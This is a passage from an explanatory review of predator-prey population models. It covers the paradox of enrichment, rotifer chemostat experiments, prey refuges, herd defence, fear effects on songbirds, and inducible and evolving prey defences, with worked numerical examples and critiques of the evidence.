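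Fussmann and colleagues ran 18 trials of 16 to 120 days and counted the rotifers and algae daily. In the 14 trials with little nitrogen, both species survived, and they cycled only at intermediate dilution rates. The lower threshold for cycling was somewhere between 0.32 and 0.64 per day, and the upper one was about 1.16 per day. In one trial they lowered the dilution rate from 1.15 to 0.95 partway through, and a steady population began to cycle. In all four trials with more than six times as much nitrogen, the rotifers grazed the algae down to very low densities and then died out.

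This is strong evidence for the Hopf thresholds, because the team took the model's parameters from separate measurements and published work instead of fitting them to the cycles. The evidence for extinction by enrichment is weaker. All four trials used the same nitrogen concentration and about the same dilution rate, so they show that a rich system can collapse but not how much enrichment it takes. Both thresholds also occurred at slightly higher dilution rates than the model predicted, and the real cycles were longer. The team suspected that the model lacked some mechanism, such as changes in the algae's food quality during the large cycles.

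Laboratory cycles had generally died out after a while, so it was unclear whether predator and prey could sustain them indefinitely. For *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) ran chemostats with the same rotifer for much longer, collecting about 2,000 days of measurements over more than ten years, according to the University of Oldenburg. The vessels held 0.8 litres, and the prey was either *Chlorella* or another alga, *Monoraphidium minutum*. One culture lasted more than a year and went through more than 50 cycles, or about 300 rotifer generations. The average cycle took 6.7 days, and the predators trailed the prey by about a quarter of a cycle, as in the classical theory.

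In the five trials with *Monoraphidium*, the cycles of the two species kept a steady lag for 66 per cent of the time, typically for 58 days at a stretch. For the rest of the time both species kept oscillating, but the lag between them drifted before becoming steady again without intervention. Blasius and colleagues also found apparently regular stretches in randomly shuffled data, but these typically lasted only 15 days.

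Blasius and colleagues attributed the breaks to chance because a model with random variation in growth rates reproduced them. *The effect of demographic stochasticity on predatory-prey oscillations* (2023) gives a related reason to expect the timing of cycles to drift. In the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model, random births, deaths and catches push the populations forward or backward along their cycle. But Blasius and colleagues adjusted the noise level and several other parameters by hand to fit their data, so their model's match doesn't rule out other causes. Van Velzen (2022), in *Quantifying the capacity for contemporary trait changes to drive intermittent predator-prey cycles*, considers changes in the organisms' traits as one such cause.

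Three further trials tested what drives the cycles. In two, the team varied the nutrient supply every eight days, and the populations cycled at the same interval without the irregular breaks. In the third, they raised the dilution rate and the oscillations died out, as expected beyond a Hopf bifurcation.

Outside such vessels the evidence for the paradox is mixed. *Scrounging by foragers can resolve the paradox of enrichment* (Toyokawa, 2017) cites several studies that support it in simple systems and several that reject it. Prey that hide or defend themselves can prevent the collapse, and so can predators that steal food from each other. In Toyokawa's model some predators hunt while others scrounge, waiting to take a share of the catch. As predators multiply, a larger proportion of them scrounge, so each predator on average kills fewer prey. If the hunter keeps less than a fraction m h/e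 of each catch (one half in the running example), enrichment never destabilises the equilibrium.

### Predators that share their food

All these models assume that how much a predator eats depends only on the density of prey. Arditi and Ginzburg (1989), in *Coupling in Predator-Prey Dynamics*, argued that it should usually depend on the number of prey per predator. For example, two coyotes hunting jackrabbits in different places on a given day barely affect each other, so each one's catch depends on how many rabbits there are. Over a year, twice as many coyotes have to divide roughly the same supply of rabbits. Population models run on the longer time scale, so in Arditi and Ginzburg's view they should use the longer-term response.

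Replacing x by the ratio x/y in the disc equation turns the response into a x/(y + a h x). With the same parameter values as in the running example, though a now has different units, each predator needs 20 prey to break even. The equilibrium is then 38 prey and 1.9 predators at a carrying capacity of K = 40, and 95 prey and 4.75 predators at K = 100. Raising K increases both populations in the same proportion and has no effect on stability, so the paradox of enrichment disappears.

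Populations with ratio-dependent predators can still cycle if the predators attack efficiently enough, but very efficient predators eat all the prey and then starve, as happened in Gause's *Didinium* cultures. In the Rosenzweig-MacArthur equations, predators can never eat all the prey.

Arditi and Ginzburg's best evidence is a field study of snails that eat barnacles. The number eaten per snail gave different curves for groups of one, two, three and four snails when they plotted it against barnacle density, but the points fell close to a single curve when they plotted it against barnacles per snail. In an experiment with predatory mites, the number of prey eaten per mite stayed about the same when the total numbers changed but the ratio stayed at four prey per predator. This result is weaker evidence because mites that were full would also eat the same amount at every density. Both studies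 lasted about a day, while the argument concerns much longer time scales.

The ecologist Peter Abrams objected that ratio dependence adds assumptions that the evidence doesn't justify. Interference is the drop in each predator's intake as predators become more numerous. *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* reports that most measurements of it fall between no interference and the amount that ratio dependence assumes. *Predator size affects the intensity of mutual interference in a predatory mirid*, a study of a predatory bug, also found that a formula with interference fitted better than Holling's.

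The rotifer experiments don't settle the dispute, because Arditi and Ginzburg accept that the older form may suit well-mixed systems such as chemostats. In a lake or a forest, food is patchy and predators gather where it is plentiful, so a modeller who assumes no interference will probably exaggerate the danger of enrichment.

### Chaos in longer food chains

Two populations with fixed parameters can settle, cycle or die out, but the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem rules out anything more complicated. A third species removes that restriction. In 1991 Alan Hastings and Thomas Powell studied a food chain in which a top predator eats a predator that eats the prey, with a type II response at both links. Each link tends to cycle at its own rate, and for some parameter values the populations fluctuate without ever repeating.

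This is chaos in the mathematical sense. The densities stay within bounds and the equations contain no randomness, but two runs that start almost identically drift apart until their densities at any given time are unrelated. A forecaster who miscounts the prey by one per cent can still predict the range of future densities, but not the year of the next peak. Blasius and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment that demonstrated chaos in a living microbial food web.

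## Prey that hide or stand together

In the models so far, prey do nothing to protect themselves, and a predator can reach all of them. Many real prey hide, or gather in herds that are hard to attack. Both defences change how many prey a predator catches at a given density, so they move the thresholds at which predators die out or cycles begin.

### Hiding a fraction of the prey

A refuge is anything that keeps some prey out of a predator's reach, such as a burrow, a thicket or deep water. The most common model assumes that a fixed fraction s of the prey stays hidden. Predators then search among (1 − s) x prey, and the functional response becomes

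f(x) = a (1 − s) x/(1 + a (1 − s) h x)

This is the disc equation with a(1 − s) in place of a. Cruzado-Quispe, López-de-la-Cruz and Seminario-Huertas (2026) point out in *Forward and pullback attraction under worst-case and ergodic exponents* that adding such a refuge only changes the parameters of the model without one.

If a quarter of the prey hide, the attack rate in the running example falls from 0.1 to 0.075. The predators then need 26.7 prey per square kilometre to maintain their numbers instead of 20, and the Hopf threshold rises from K = 60 to K = 80. At K = 70, the populations therefore cycle without the refuge but settle to a steady state with it. Hiding a quarter of the prey has the same effect on stability as reducing K by a quarter, from 70 to 52.5.

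At K = 70, the cycles stop once more than 14 per cent of the prey hide. Above 71 per cent, too few prey are exposed to sustain the predators, which die out. *Dynamic consequences of prey refuges in a simple model system* (2003) reports the same sequence, from cycles to a steady balance to predator extinction. Between those limits, a refuge can help the predators. When a quarter of the prey hide, the equilibrium number of predators rises from 14.3 to 16.5, because the larger prey population produces more young. The equilibrium number of predators starts to fall only when more than 43 per cent of the prey hide.

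In these equations, hiding has no drawbacks for the prey. In nature, an animal that stays in its burrow finds less food and fewer mates, so the model probably overstates how much hiding increases the prey population.

Real refuges also change from month to month as vegetation grows and dies back. Cruzado-Quispe and colleagues let the hidden fraction of prey vary randomly within a band, and proved that this variation harms the predators even if the average stays the same. Suppose K = 30 and 30 per cent of the prey hide. A few introduced predators then have 0.51 births each per unit of time against 0.5 deaths, so they can barely establish themselves. If the hidden share alternates between 5 and 55 per cent, births average 0.495 and the predators die out. Because the functional response flattens as available prey increase, predators gain less when few prey hide than they lose when many do.

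### Hiding a fixed number

A refuge may instead hold a fixed number of prey, as when a hillside has a limited number of burrows. The biologist John Maynard Smith compared this kind of refuge with one that protects a fixed fraction of the prey, using the Lotka-Volterra model. The model's endless cycles persist with a fixed-fraction refuge but die away with a fixed-number refuge. With burrows for five prey per square kilometre in the running example, the equilibrium is 15 prey and 15 predators, and a small disturbance halves about every 2.8 time units.

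A refuge that holds a fixed number of prey protects a larger share of them when they are rare. If five can hide, half are safe when the density is 10, but only one in twenty when it is 100. As with a type III response, the risk to each animal therefore falls when prey are rare, which pushes the population back towards its equilibrium. A refuge for a fixed fraction protects the same share at every density, so it does not have this effect. *Prey refuges and predator-prey stability* reports more generally that a hidden share that falls as prey density rises is one of the patterns that can stabilise a Lotka-Volterra system.

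With type II predators and K = 100, a refuge that protects a fixed fraction of the prey has to hide 40 per cent of them to stop the cycles, which is 13 out of 33 at equilibrium. A refuge that protects a fixed number needs to hide only about six out of 26.

Křivan (2013), in *Behavioral refuges and predator–prey coexistence*, removed the carrying capacity altogether, so that only predators could limit the prey. Without a refuge, type II predators can't coexist with such prey at all. With room for b prey in the refuge, the equilibrium is stable if

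b > h m²/(a (e − m h)²)

or more than 20 in the running example. With that many hidden, no amount of enrichment brings the cycles back in the model with a carrying capacity either. In Křivan's simulations, smaller refuges produced limit cycles, which grew without bound as the refuge shrank to a critical size. Even a large refuge didn't guarantee coexistence, because from some starting densities the prey outgrew the predators and kept multiplying. That last result depends on leaving out the carrying capacity.

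Gause and his colleagues saw a refuge of this kind in 1936. When yeast was scarce, it settled into a sediment that the single-celled predators swimming above couldn't reach, and both populations fluctuated without dying out. A similar sediment may have damped the cycles in Gause's earlier *Paramecium bursaria* cultures.

### Safety in numbers

Wolves can kill a lone musk ox but rarely succeed against herds of two to six, and a 1965 study recorded no successful attack on a larger herd. Freedman and Wolkowicz (1986), in *Predator-Prey Systems with Group Defence*, used this example to argue that more prey is not always better for a predator. They also cited insect swarms, in which a predator struggles to single out one victim, and microbes that grow more slowly when a nutrient becomes too concentrated.

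To represent such a defence, a modeller can let the attack rate fall as the prey crowd together, from a to a/(1 + c x²), where c measures the strength of the defence. Prakash and Vamsi (2025), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Studies on Additional Food Provided Prey-Predator Systems*, put this rate into Holling's argument about searching and handling time. In the simplest case the result is

f(x) = a x/(1 + a h x + c x²)

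Ecologists call this the type IV response. It rises like the type II curve at first, peaks at x = 1/√c, and then falls towards zero. With c = 0.0005, each predator eats 1.06 prey per unit of time at the peak, which is at 44.7 prey per square kilometre, and 0.91 at a density of 100.

Setting predator births equal to deaths now gives a quadratic equation, e a x = m (1 + a h x + c x²). In the running example, its solutions are 27.6 and 72.4. Predators increase only while prey density is between these values. Below the range they can't find enough prey, and above it the herds are too well defended.

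The predators die out if the prey's carrying capacity, K, is below 27.6, coexist with the prey at a steady density up to about K = 63, and then cycle. From K = 72.4, prey at their carrying capacity are dense enough to defend themselves, so a few predators that arrive among them starve. If K is only slightly higher than 72.4, predators already living there can keep cycling with the prey, because their hunting holds the prey below the safe density. Whether the predators survive then depends on the starting numbers.

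### Enrichment that kills the predators

Freedman and Wolkowicz illustrated this sequence with a numerical example, using figures chosen for convenience. The predators break even at prey densities of 2.46 and 5.49. When the prey's carrying capacity K is 4, the populations settle to a steady balance. At K = 6 they cycle from some starting points, including the old balance, but from others the predators die out. At K = 7 the predators die out from almost every starting point. A sudden enrichment from 4 to 6 would therefore probably do no lasting harm, but a further step to 7 would wipe out the predators. Wolkowicz later showed that, in such models generally, enough enrichment causes the predators to die out from almost all starting densities.

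This supports Rosenzweig's warning about enrichment, but for a different reason. With group defence, the predators in the model die out even without chance events, while the prey thrive.

Freedman and Wolkowicz found that interference among predators prevents the extinction, though in their examples the surviving predators were so scarce that chance could still remove them. This result depends heavily on their formula for interference, in which total feeding rises as predator density raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is one half, a hundredfold fall in predators makes each survivor feed ten times faster, and the feeding rate has no upper limit. A few remaining wolves would always eat well, however large the musk ox herds. Prakash and Vamsi instead treat interference as time that predators lose in encounters with each other. Rare predators lose almost no time this way but gain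 nothing extra, so this kind of interference can't save them.

### Two stable outcomes and a sudden collapse

A slightly stronger defence gives a simpler case of bistability. With c = 0.0006, the predators break even at 33.3 and 50 prey. In a habitat with K = 60, both 33.3 prey with 14.8 predators and 60 prey with no predators are stable states. Predators introduced to the second state at a density of one per square kilometre die out. A boundary through the equilibrium at 50 prey separates the starting densities that lead to each stable state. That equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts the populations from two directions and repels them from all others.

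If the defence strengthens further, the two break-even densities move closer together. They meet at 40 prey when

c = (a (e − m h)/(2 m))²

which is 0.000625 in the running example. Beyond this value there is no prey density at which the predators can grow. The stable equilibrium and the saddle have merged and vanished, a change that mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation.

A manager who watched only the number of predators would probably notice the collapse too late. At K = 60, the predators' equilibrium density is still 13.3 just before the threshold, but beyond it they die out completely. Weakening the defence slightly doesn't bring them back, because the prey are now at their carrying capacity and well protected. A few reintroduced predators can multiply only if c falls below about 0.00056.

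These results require a predator's feeding rate to fall when prey are dense, and the evidence for that is limited. Jeschke and Tollrian (2007), in *Prey swarming*, tested four predators on dense populations of water fleas. Two of the three kinds of insect larvae became confused and caught fewer, but the third kind, a dragonfly larva, and the newt larvae did not. Adding earlier studies, they counted confusion in 16 of 25 predator-prey systems. But Jeschke and Tollrian (2005) had found that hump-shaped responses are rather uncommon, because confusion can lower the whole curve without making it fall at high densities. Group defence can therefore drive predators extinct in the models, but this is probably not common in nature. Freedman and Wolkowicz also noted that predators in the field can switch to other prey.

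### Attacks at the edge of a herd

Another formula is based on the shape of the herd. Yadav, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ecological system with fear induced group defence and prey refuge* that predators mostly strike animals on the outside. A compact herd of x animals covers an area proportional to x, so the length of its edge is proportional to √x, and the response becomes a√x. If the herd grows fourfold, a predator meets only twice as many animals.

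Unlike the hump-shaped response, this curve never falls, so a larger herd always provides more food for predators. The response still destabilises the populations because the risk to each animal, a/√x, decreases as the herd grows, the reverse of what happens with a fixed number of burrows. If handling takes no time, the equilibrium is stable only while K is less than three times x*. The linear response has no such limit.

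The formula fails for small herds because the risk to each animal increases without limit as x approaches zero. Predators can therefore eat the last prey in a finite time. A few animals have no protected interior, so a modeller should switch to an ordinary response at low densities.

### Lions and wildebeest

*Group formation stabilizes predator–prey dynamics* (Fryxell, Mosser and colleagues, 2007) examines how herding affects lions in Tanzania's Serengeti. The researchers drove a 391-kilometre route 33 times between 2004 and 2007 and counted herds of eight species that lions eat. In every species, the number of herds rose more slowly than the number of animals. Because lions encounter herds rather than scattered individuals, doubling the number of wildebeest much less than doubles a lion's encounters with them.

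Lions also live in groups, with an average of 6.3 adults in each pride. Lions that hunt together search much the same ground, so the pride finds little more than one lion would and has to share it. When Fryxell and colleagues put both kinds of grouping into the type II response, the predicted kill rate at 49.6 wildebeest per square kilometre fell by 90 per cent, from 0.674 to 0.064 wildebeest per lion per day. Seasonal migration had a similar effect, with predicted feeding 82 per cent lower in the months when few wildebeest were present. The 90 per cent figure probably exaggerates the benefit of grouping, because no lion could eat the two-thirds of a wildebeest per day predicted without it.

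The team then tested the stability of the populations for many combinations of lion mortality and conversion efficiency. Most combinations were unstable when both species were solitary. Grouping by either species enlarged the stable region, and grouping by both enlarged it most. As with a refuge that protects a fixed fraction of prey, fewer encounters lower the effective attack rate, which raises the Hopf threshold. The number of herds increases more slowly than the number of animals, which reduces stability, as in the square-root model, but here the overall drop in encounters has a larger effect. Fryxell and colleagues found that a straight-line relation between herds and animals would be even more stabilising.

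The historical counts show no sign of lion cycles and little connection between lion and wildebeest numbers. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because earlier research had already found that food limits the wildebeest more than predation does, and migration would also steady the populations. The field measurements are stronger evidence. Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues (2022) confirmed the relation between herds and animals with 80 monthly censuses in *Stabilizing effects of group formation by Serengeti herbivores on predator-prey dynamics*.

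The model implies that large prides should go hungry, which is a puzzle. In *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations*, Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues propose that lions either split into smaller hunting parties or cooperate during the hunt. Both explanations are plausible in their models, which draw on 12 years of radio-collar data from lionesses, according to the University of Guelph's *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions* (2026).

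### Extra food and disease

Prakash and Vamsi's recent model combines prey defence with extra food that doesn't reproduce, which a grower might supply to support insects that eat pests. The food partly offsets the prey's defence. In the running example with c = 0.0005, suppose predators find the extra food while searching and lose no time eating it. If it alone could support a tenth of the births they need, the range of prey densities in which they can grow widens from 27.6–72.4 to about 23–88. A grower who supplied it could therefore keep predators alive among pests otherwise too numerous for them.

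In *Dynamics of Diseased-Impacted Prey Populations*, Antwi-Fordjour, Overton and Lee (2025) add an infection to the prey population. Healthy prey form herds, which the model represents by raising their density to a power between 0 and 1, while predators hunt infected prey individually. Healthy prey also suffer an Allee effect, so each animal reproduces less successfully when the population is small. Depending on the strength of the herding and of the Allee effect, healthy prey, infected prey and predators all coexist, the infection disappears, or every population dies out.

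In the simulations, adjusting the herding of healthy prey could greatly reduce the disease. But the model gives infection the same chance of spreading at each contact however tightly the prey gather, so herding can affect the disease only through the numbers of healthy prey and predators. In a real herd, close contact may also spread the infection faster, which makes the result a poor guide to managing diseased wildlife.

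## Defences that respond to danger

Many animals, and even some algae, defend themselves only when there are signs of danger, because defence leaves them with less food, slower growth or fewer young. A burrow or a herd, by contrast, protects prey whether or not a predator is near. Responses to danger vary widely in speed. A frightened bird changes its behaviour within seconds, a single-celled alga takes a few days to form a protective colony, and a population needs several generations to evolve a better defence. In each case the strength of the defence depends on how many predators there are, so predators affect even the prey they never catch.

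### Frightened song sparrows

*Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year* (Zanette, White and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of fear alone by frightening wild song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia while keeping predators away from their nests. The researchers put netting and electric fences round every nest and filmed the nests continuously to confirm that no predator got in. Loudspeakers played recordings every few minutes, day and night, in four-day periods through a 130-day breeding season. Twelve females heard predators such as hawks, owls and raccoons, while another twelve heard harmless animals with similar calls, for example a goose in place of a raven.

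The females that heard predators produced 40 per cent fewer young. They laid fewer eggs, a smaller share hatched, and more of the nestlings died. The females also nested in thornier cover and spent longer away from their eggs. Both parents brought food less often, and their broods weighed less.

Allen, Clinchy and Zanette (2022), in *Fear of predators in free-living wildlife reduces population growth over generations*, repeated the experiment over three seasons and 104 territories, and followed the young into the next year. Fifteen offspring of the frightened parents joined the breeding population, compared with 32 in the other group. The adults survived about equally well in both groups. The team estimated that the frightened population would multiply by 0.91 a year and the undisturbed one by 1.06, and projected that after five years the frightened population would be half the size of the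 other. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.80 to 1.04 and 0.96 to 1.16, overlap, so the loss of recruits is better established than the exact rate of decline.

With the fences up, the experiments could measure the harm done by fear but not its benefits. A sparrow that nests in thorns presumably loses fewer chicks to raccoons, but no raccoon could reach these nests. Without the fences, predators might also have eaten some of the chicks that died of cold or hunger, so the losses from fear and from killing don't simply add up.

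*Scared to death?*, a meta-analysis of many experiments, estimated that intimidation had, on average, 63 per cent of the total effect of predators on prey, and killing 51 per cent. The evidence from undisturbed nature is much thinner. *A skewed literature* (Peacor, Dorn and colleagues, 2022) counted more than 4,000 articles on the effects of predation risk over 29 years. Of these, 349 examined the prey's survival, reproduction or numbers, and 26 of those were attempts to explain a natural pattern. Only three of the studies linked to natural patterns examined prey numbers.

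### A birth rate that falls as predators increase

Wang, Zanette and Zou (2016), in *Modelling the fear effect in predator–prey interactions*, turned the sparrow result into an equation by dividing the prey's birth rate by 1 + k y, where k measures the strength of fear. If natural deaths are negligible, so that r is the birth rate, the prey equation of the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model becomes

dx/dt = r x/(1 + k y) − r x²/K − a x y/(1 + a h x)

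The predator equation and the prey's equilibrium density, 20 in the running example, stay the same. Fear lowers only the number of predators that these prey can support. At K = 100, the equilibrium number of predators is 16 without fear and 8 with k = 0.083.

This drop in predators can stop the cycles. The safety that prey gain while predators are busy handling others, which drives the cycles, is smaller when there are fewer predators. Crowding among the prey then outweighs it, and the equilibrium is stable if

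y* < r (1 + a h x*)²/(a² h K)

The right-hand side is 8 at K = 100, so any k above 0.083 makes the equilibrium stable. At k = 0.083, the birth rate at equilibrium is 40 per cent lower than it would be without fear. The match with the sparrows is a coincidence, but it shows that the model doesn't need an unrealistic amount of fear.

Wang and colleagues also found that a stable balance can exist alongside a stable cycle. Populations that start close to the balance settle into it, while those that start far from it keep cycling, so a single hard winter could set off lasting swings. This happened only for some parameter combinations, and it can't happen in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model. If predators have a linear functional response, fear has no effect on stability, and prey with a carrying capacity always settle to a steady balance.

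In the model, fear makes the predators decline until the prey are as numerous as before, whereas Allen and colleagues project fewer sparrows. The difference arises because the loudspeakers kept playing at the same rate no matter how few sparrows were left. Raccoons and owls also eat many other things, so their numbers probably depend little on song sparrows. A two-species model is therefore a poor description of the birds that inspired it.

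Fear also has no benefit for the prey in this model. It lowers the birth rate but leaves the attack rate at a, so a fearless animal would have more young at no greater risk. A realistic model would need a lower attack rate for frightened prey, but nobody could estimate that rate from fenced nests.

### Defences that prey build on demand

An inducible defence is one that prey build up when they sense predators and drop when the danger passes. Crucian carp grow deeper bodies when pike are around, which makes them harder to swallow. The rotifer *Brachionus calyciflorus*, the predator in the chemostat experiments described earlier, is itself prey to a larger rotifer and grows long spines in its presence. Some green algae of the family Scenedesmaceae live mostly as single cells but form colonies of up to eight when rotifers or water fleas graze on them. *Inducible defenses and the dynamics of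 planktonic food chains* (van der Stap, 2007) reports that water filtered from a rotifer culture is enough to trigger the change, so the algae must be responding to a dissolved chemical. Rotifers eat the colonies more slowly, mainly because each colony takes longer to handle.

A model of such a defence divides the prey into undefended animals, x₁, and defended ones, x₂, with handling times h₁ and h₂. Let x be their total and D = 1 + a h₁ x₁ + a h₂ x₂. The equations are

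dx₁/dt = r x₁ (1 − x/K) − a x₁ y/D − s(y) x₁ + w(y) x₂

dx₂/dt = r x₂ (1 − x/K) − a x₂ y/D + s(y) x₁ − w(y) x₂

dy/dt = e a x y/D − m y

Here s(y) is the rate at which undefended prey take up the defence, and w(y) is the rate at which defended prey drop it. As predator density y rises, s(y) increases and w(y) decreases.

Vos, Kooi and colleagues (2004), in *Inducible defences and the paradox of enrichment*, found that the paradox can disappear altogether in models of this type. For a range of predator death rates, the populations settle to a steady balance at every level of enrichment. Vos and colleagues traced this to the difference in handling times.

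In the running example, suppose that undefended prey take 0.5 units of time to handle and defended prey 1.5, and that the prey switch so quickly that their defended share always equals y/96. At K = 100, the equilibrium is 40 prey and 24 predators, with a quarter of the prey defended and an average handling time of 0.75. If a quarter of the prey were defended permanently, the equilibrium would be the same but unstable, because K = 100 is above the Hopf threshold of 93 for that handling time.

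When the defence is flexible, more prey take it up whenever predators increase, so each predator immediately eats less. With a permanent defence, predators keep multiplying until they have reduced the number of prey, and this delay produces the cycles. The flexible defence also limits predator numbers. At a predator density of 48, half the prey would be defended, and predators could only just replace their dead even with unlimited prey. In this example, the equilibrium is stable at every carrying capacity.

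Enrichment (a higher K) raises only the predators' equilibrium in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model, but here it raises both. Increasing K from 100 to 200 takes the prey from 40 to about 142 and the predators from 24 to about 41. Vos, Verschoor and colleagues (2004, *Ecology*) found the same pattern in food chains with realistic parameter values and noted that every level also rises with enrichment in real lakes and laboratory cultures.

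If defended and undefended prey differ only in handling time, predators in the model catch both equally often, so an animal that adopts the defence protects its neighbours as much as itself. Vos, Kooi and colleagues report that their predictions still hold if the defence also lowers the attack rate, which would give the defended animal an advantage of its own.

### Algae in flasks

Van der Stap describes an experiment by Verschoor and others on algae, rotifers and a top predator. With undefended algae, the populations fluctuated widely and the top predator died out. With algae that could form colonies, the large fluctuations didn't occur. This fits the theory, but the experiment had no permanently defended algae, so it can't show whether flexibility mattered or whether the colonies were just harder to eat.

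Van der Stap compared four strains of algae in flasks with no top predator. One strain was always small, two formed colonies when rotifers were present, and one was always large. For each strain, three flasks with rotifers ran for 18 days.

| Algae | Flasks in which rotifers survived |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 3 of 3 |
| Inducible, two strains | 3 of 6 |
| Permanently defended | 0 of 3 |

The rotifers that fed on undefended algae had two marked population peaks, but they never became rare enough to be at risk of extinction. Those that fed on defended algae increased once and then declined. The number of small, edible algae left explained the extinctions better than the total amount of algae did.

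Vos, Kooi and colleagues had similarly warned that inducible defences can raise the predators' risk of extinction when a two-level food chain cycles, although they may lower it in three-level chains. But the flasks are a weak test of the theory's main prediction, a steady balance. Van der Stap added no fresh medium and removed 5 of the original 150 millilitres every day, so more than half of each culture was gone by the end. The rotifers went through one boom and its aftermath, with no equilibrium to settle to.

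A 2024 study tested three strains of the single-celled *Paramecium aurelia* with a flatworm that eats it. Only the strain that never builds a defence died out sooner with more nutrients, as the theory predicts. But the numbers of all three strains fluctuated less relative to their average when nutrients were plentiful, the opposite of what the paradox of enrichment predicts. Whether the defence stabilised the populations therefore depends on whether stability is measured by time to extinction or by relative fluctuation.

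### When switching does harm

Prey can do worse when they switch their defences on and off faster. *The double-edged sword of inducible defences* (Kath, Gaedke and van Velzen, 2022) modelled two algal species that share one consumer and varied the maximum switching rate over five orders of magnitude. The faster the algae switched, the fewer algae and the more consumers there were.

At equilibrium, both forms of a species must keep a constant density. If the defended form is reproducing faster than it dies, its density can stay constant only if it loses members to the undefended form, which must be dying faster than it reproduces. The net flow therefore always runs from the fitter form to the less fit one. Faster switching moves more algae into the less fit form, and the consumers eat them.

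The argument covers only steady conditions, where an alga gains least from being flexible. If the number of consumers changes from week to week, algae that adjust may still do better than algae that can't. Kath and colleagues also tested fairly slow switching. It removed most of the cycles in which the total algae and the consumer peaked half a cycle apart, but ordinary predator-prey cycles, with their quarter-cycle lag, persisted.

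Switching can also change which species survive. In some cases, one alga's well-defended form kept supplying new members to its undefended form, which then outcompeted the other species' undefended form and drove that species out. *Inducible defense destabilizes predator–prey dynamics* (van Velzen, Thieser and colleagues, 2018) reports that an inducible defence can cause instability when there is more than one predator. Inducible defences therefore do not always have the stabilising effect that Kopp and Gabriel note in many models.

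### Defences that evolve

A population can also change its defences without any individual changing. If some algae are harder to digest than others, heavy grazing leaves mostly the tougher ones to reproduce, and their share grows. Algae divide so quickly that this can happen during a single predator-prey cycle.

Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, grew rotifers and algae together in chemostats and varied the algae's ancestry. When all the algae descended from one cell, the rotifers peaked a quarter of a cycle after the algae, as the classical models predict. When the algae came from several genetic lines, the cycles were longer and the rotifers peaked almost exactly when the algae were scarcest.

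In some of the mixed cultures, the algae stopped cycling. One vessel went through three ordinary cycles of about 12 days each. Then, between days 45 and 55, with no change in the experimental conditions, the algae dropped to a low and nearly constant density, while the rotifers kept cycling, now about every 16.5 days. Anyone who saw only the counts would conclude that the rotifers weren't eating the algae.

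Yoshida and colleagues explain the hidden cycle with a model of two algal types, one vulnerable and one defended. When rotifers are common, they eat the vulnerable algae, and the defended algae use the nutrients this frees. The total amount of algae barely changes, but the rotifers decline because the defended algae are poor food. With few rotifers left, the vulnerable algae grow slightly faster than the defended ones and take over again, and the rotifers recover.

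The total number of algae stays constant only if the defence works well and slows growth only slightly. At equilibrium, the vulnerable type's faster growth balances its extra deaths from predation. Suppose the vulnerable type grows faster by 0.05 per unit of time, and rotifers attack it at a rate of 0.1 and the defended type at 0.02. If handling time is ignored, then 0.05 = (0.1 − 0.02) y, where y is the number of predators, so y is about 0.6. Halving the difference in growth rate halves the number of predators, lengthens the cycle and makes the total number of algae even steadier.

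Several of the model's predictions held in cultures of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a virus that infects it, where the team could follow the evolution of the bacteria. These results are much stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the rotifer data would have been. They also cast doubt on a common method in ecology, judging how strongly two species interact by how closely their numbers move together. The method could miss interactions that are strong enough to make the prey evolve.

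Evolution in the prey can save the predators. Hermann and Becks (2022), in *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction*, grew rotifers with a mix of two strains of the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a defended one that grows in clumps and an undefended one that divides faster. They added enough salt to kill more rotifers without noticeably slowing the algae's growth. In theory, as the salt reduces the number of rotifers, the defended algae lose their advantage, and the undefended algae increase until the remaining rotifers have enough to eat.

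The experiment used seven starting mixtures of defended and undefended algae, three salt concentrations and ten replicates of each combination, 210 cultures in all. The rotifers grew in every mixture at the lowest concentration and declined in every mixture at the highest. At the middle concentration, the outcome depended on the mixture. If most of the algae were defended at the start, the rotifers died out before the undefended strain became common enough to feed them.

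Each culture ran for eight days, or about four rotifer generations, which is too short for the rotifers to have adapted to the salt or to show whether the rescued populations would have lasted. No new defence arose, since Hermann and Becks supplied both strains at the start. A population that had already lost its undefended algae could not have been rescued this way.

### Precise thresholds and missing measurements

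Models of responsive prey, especially those of fear, have multiplied much faster than the data. Antwi-Fordjour, Parshad and colleagues (2021), in *Fear-driven extinction and (de)stabilization*, list successors to the 2016 fear model that add refuges, cooperative hunting and various functional responses. Most such papers add a term, find the equilibria, and prove where they gain or lose stability.

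The precise thresholds in these models depend on assumed parameter values. Wang and colleagues illustrate bistability with a birth rate of 2.671 and a crowding coefficient of 0.0004, and cite no measurements for either. Sasmal and Takeuchi (2021), in *Modeling the Allee effects induced by cost of predation fear*, assume that fear affects prey less when they are numerous, and find that small populations can die out where large ones survive. The range of birth rates where this happens begins at 1.866, or 1 + √3/2, which results from setting four parameters to 1 and the crowding coefficient to 0.25. With a crowding coefficient of 0.3, it would begin at 1.917.

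Like many of these papers, Sasmal and Takeuchi's cites the sparrow experiment as its justification. But the experiment tested only one level of danger, so it can't show how the loss changes with predator density. If the recordings correspond to some predator density, both 1/(1 + k y) and the exponential e^(−k y) can be fitted to the observed 40 per cent loss. At twice that density, the first formula predicts a loss of 57 per cent and the second 64 per cent. Telling them apart would take several levels of danger and probably many more than 12 females at each.

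Some conclusions also come from the formulas rather than the biology. In the model of Antwi-Fordjour and colleagues, fear can drive the prey to extinction in a finite time. This result relies on a response from the same family as the square-root rule for herds, which breaks down when few prey are left. Wang and colleagues conclude that prey with a higher birth rate are less sensitive to danger, but their model fixes the prey's sensitivity, k, so it can't change with birth rate. The curve they base this on shows only which combinations of fear and birth rate lie on the boundary between stable populations and cycles.

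Models of inducible defences have a firmer basis because Vos, Kooi and colleagues took parameter values from the literature and from experiments with algae and rotifers. Later work has often reused these values. Ramos, Frodden and Aranguiz, for example, took most of their parameters from Vos and colleagues, while noting that experiments on whole populations were scarce. Because such models share inputs, agreement between them is weaker support than it seems.

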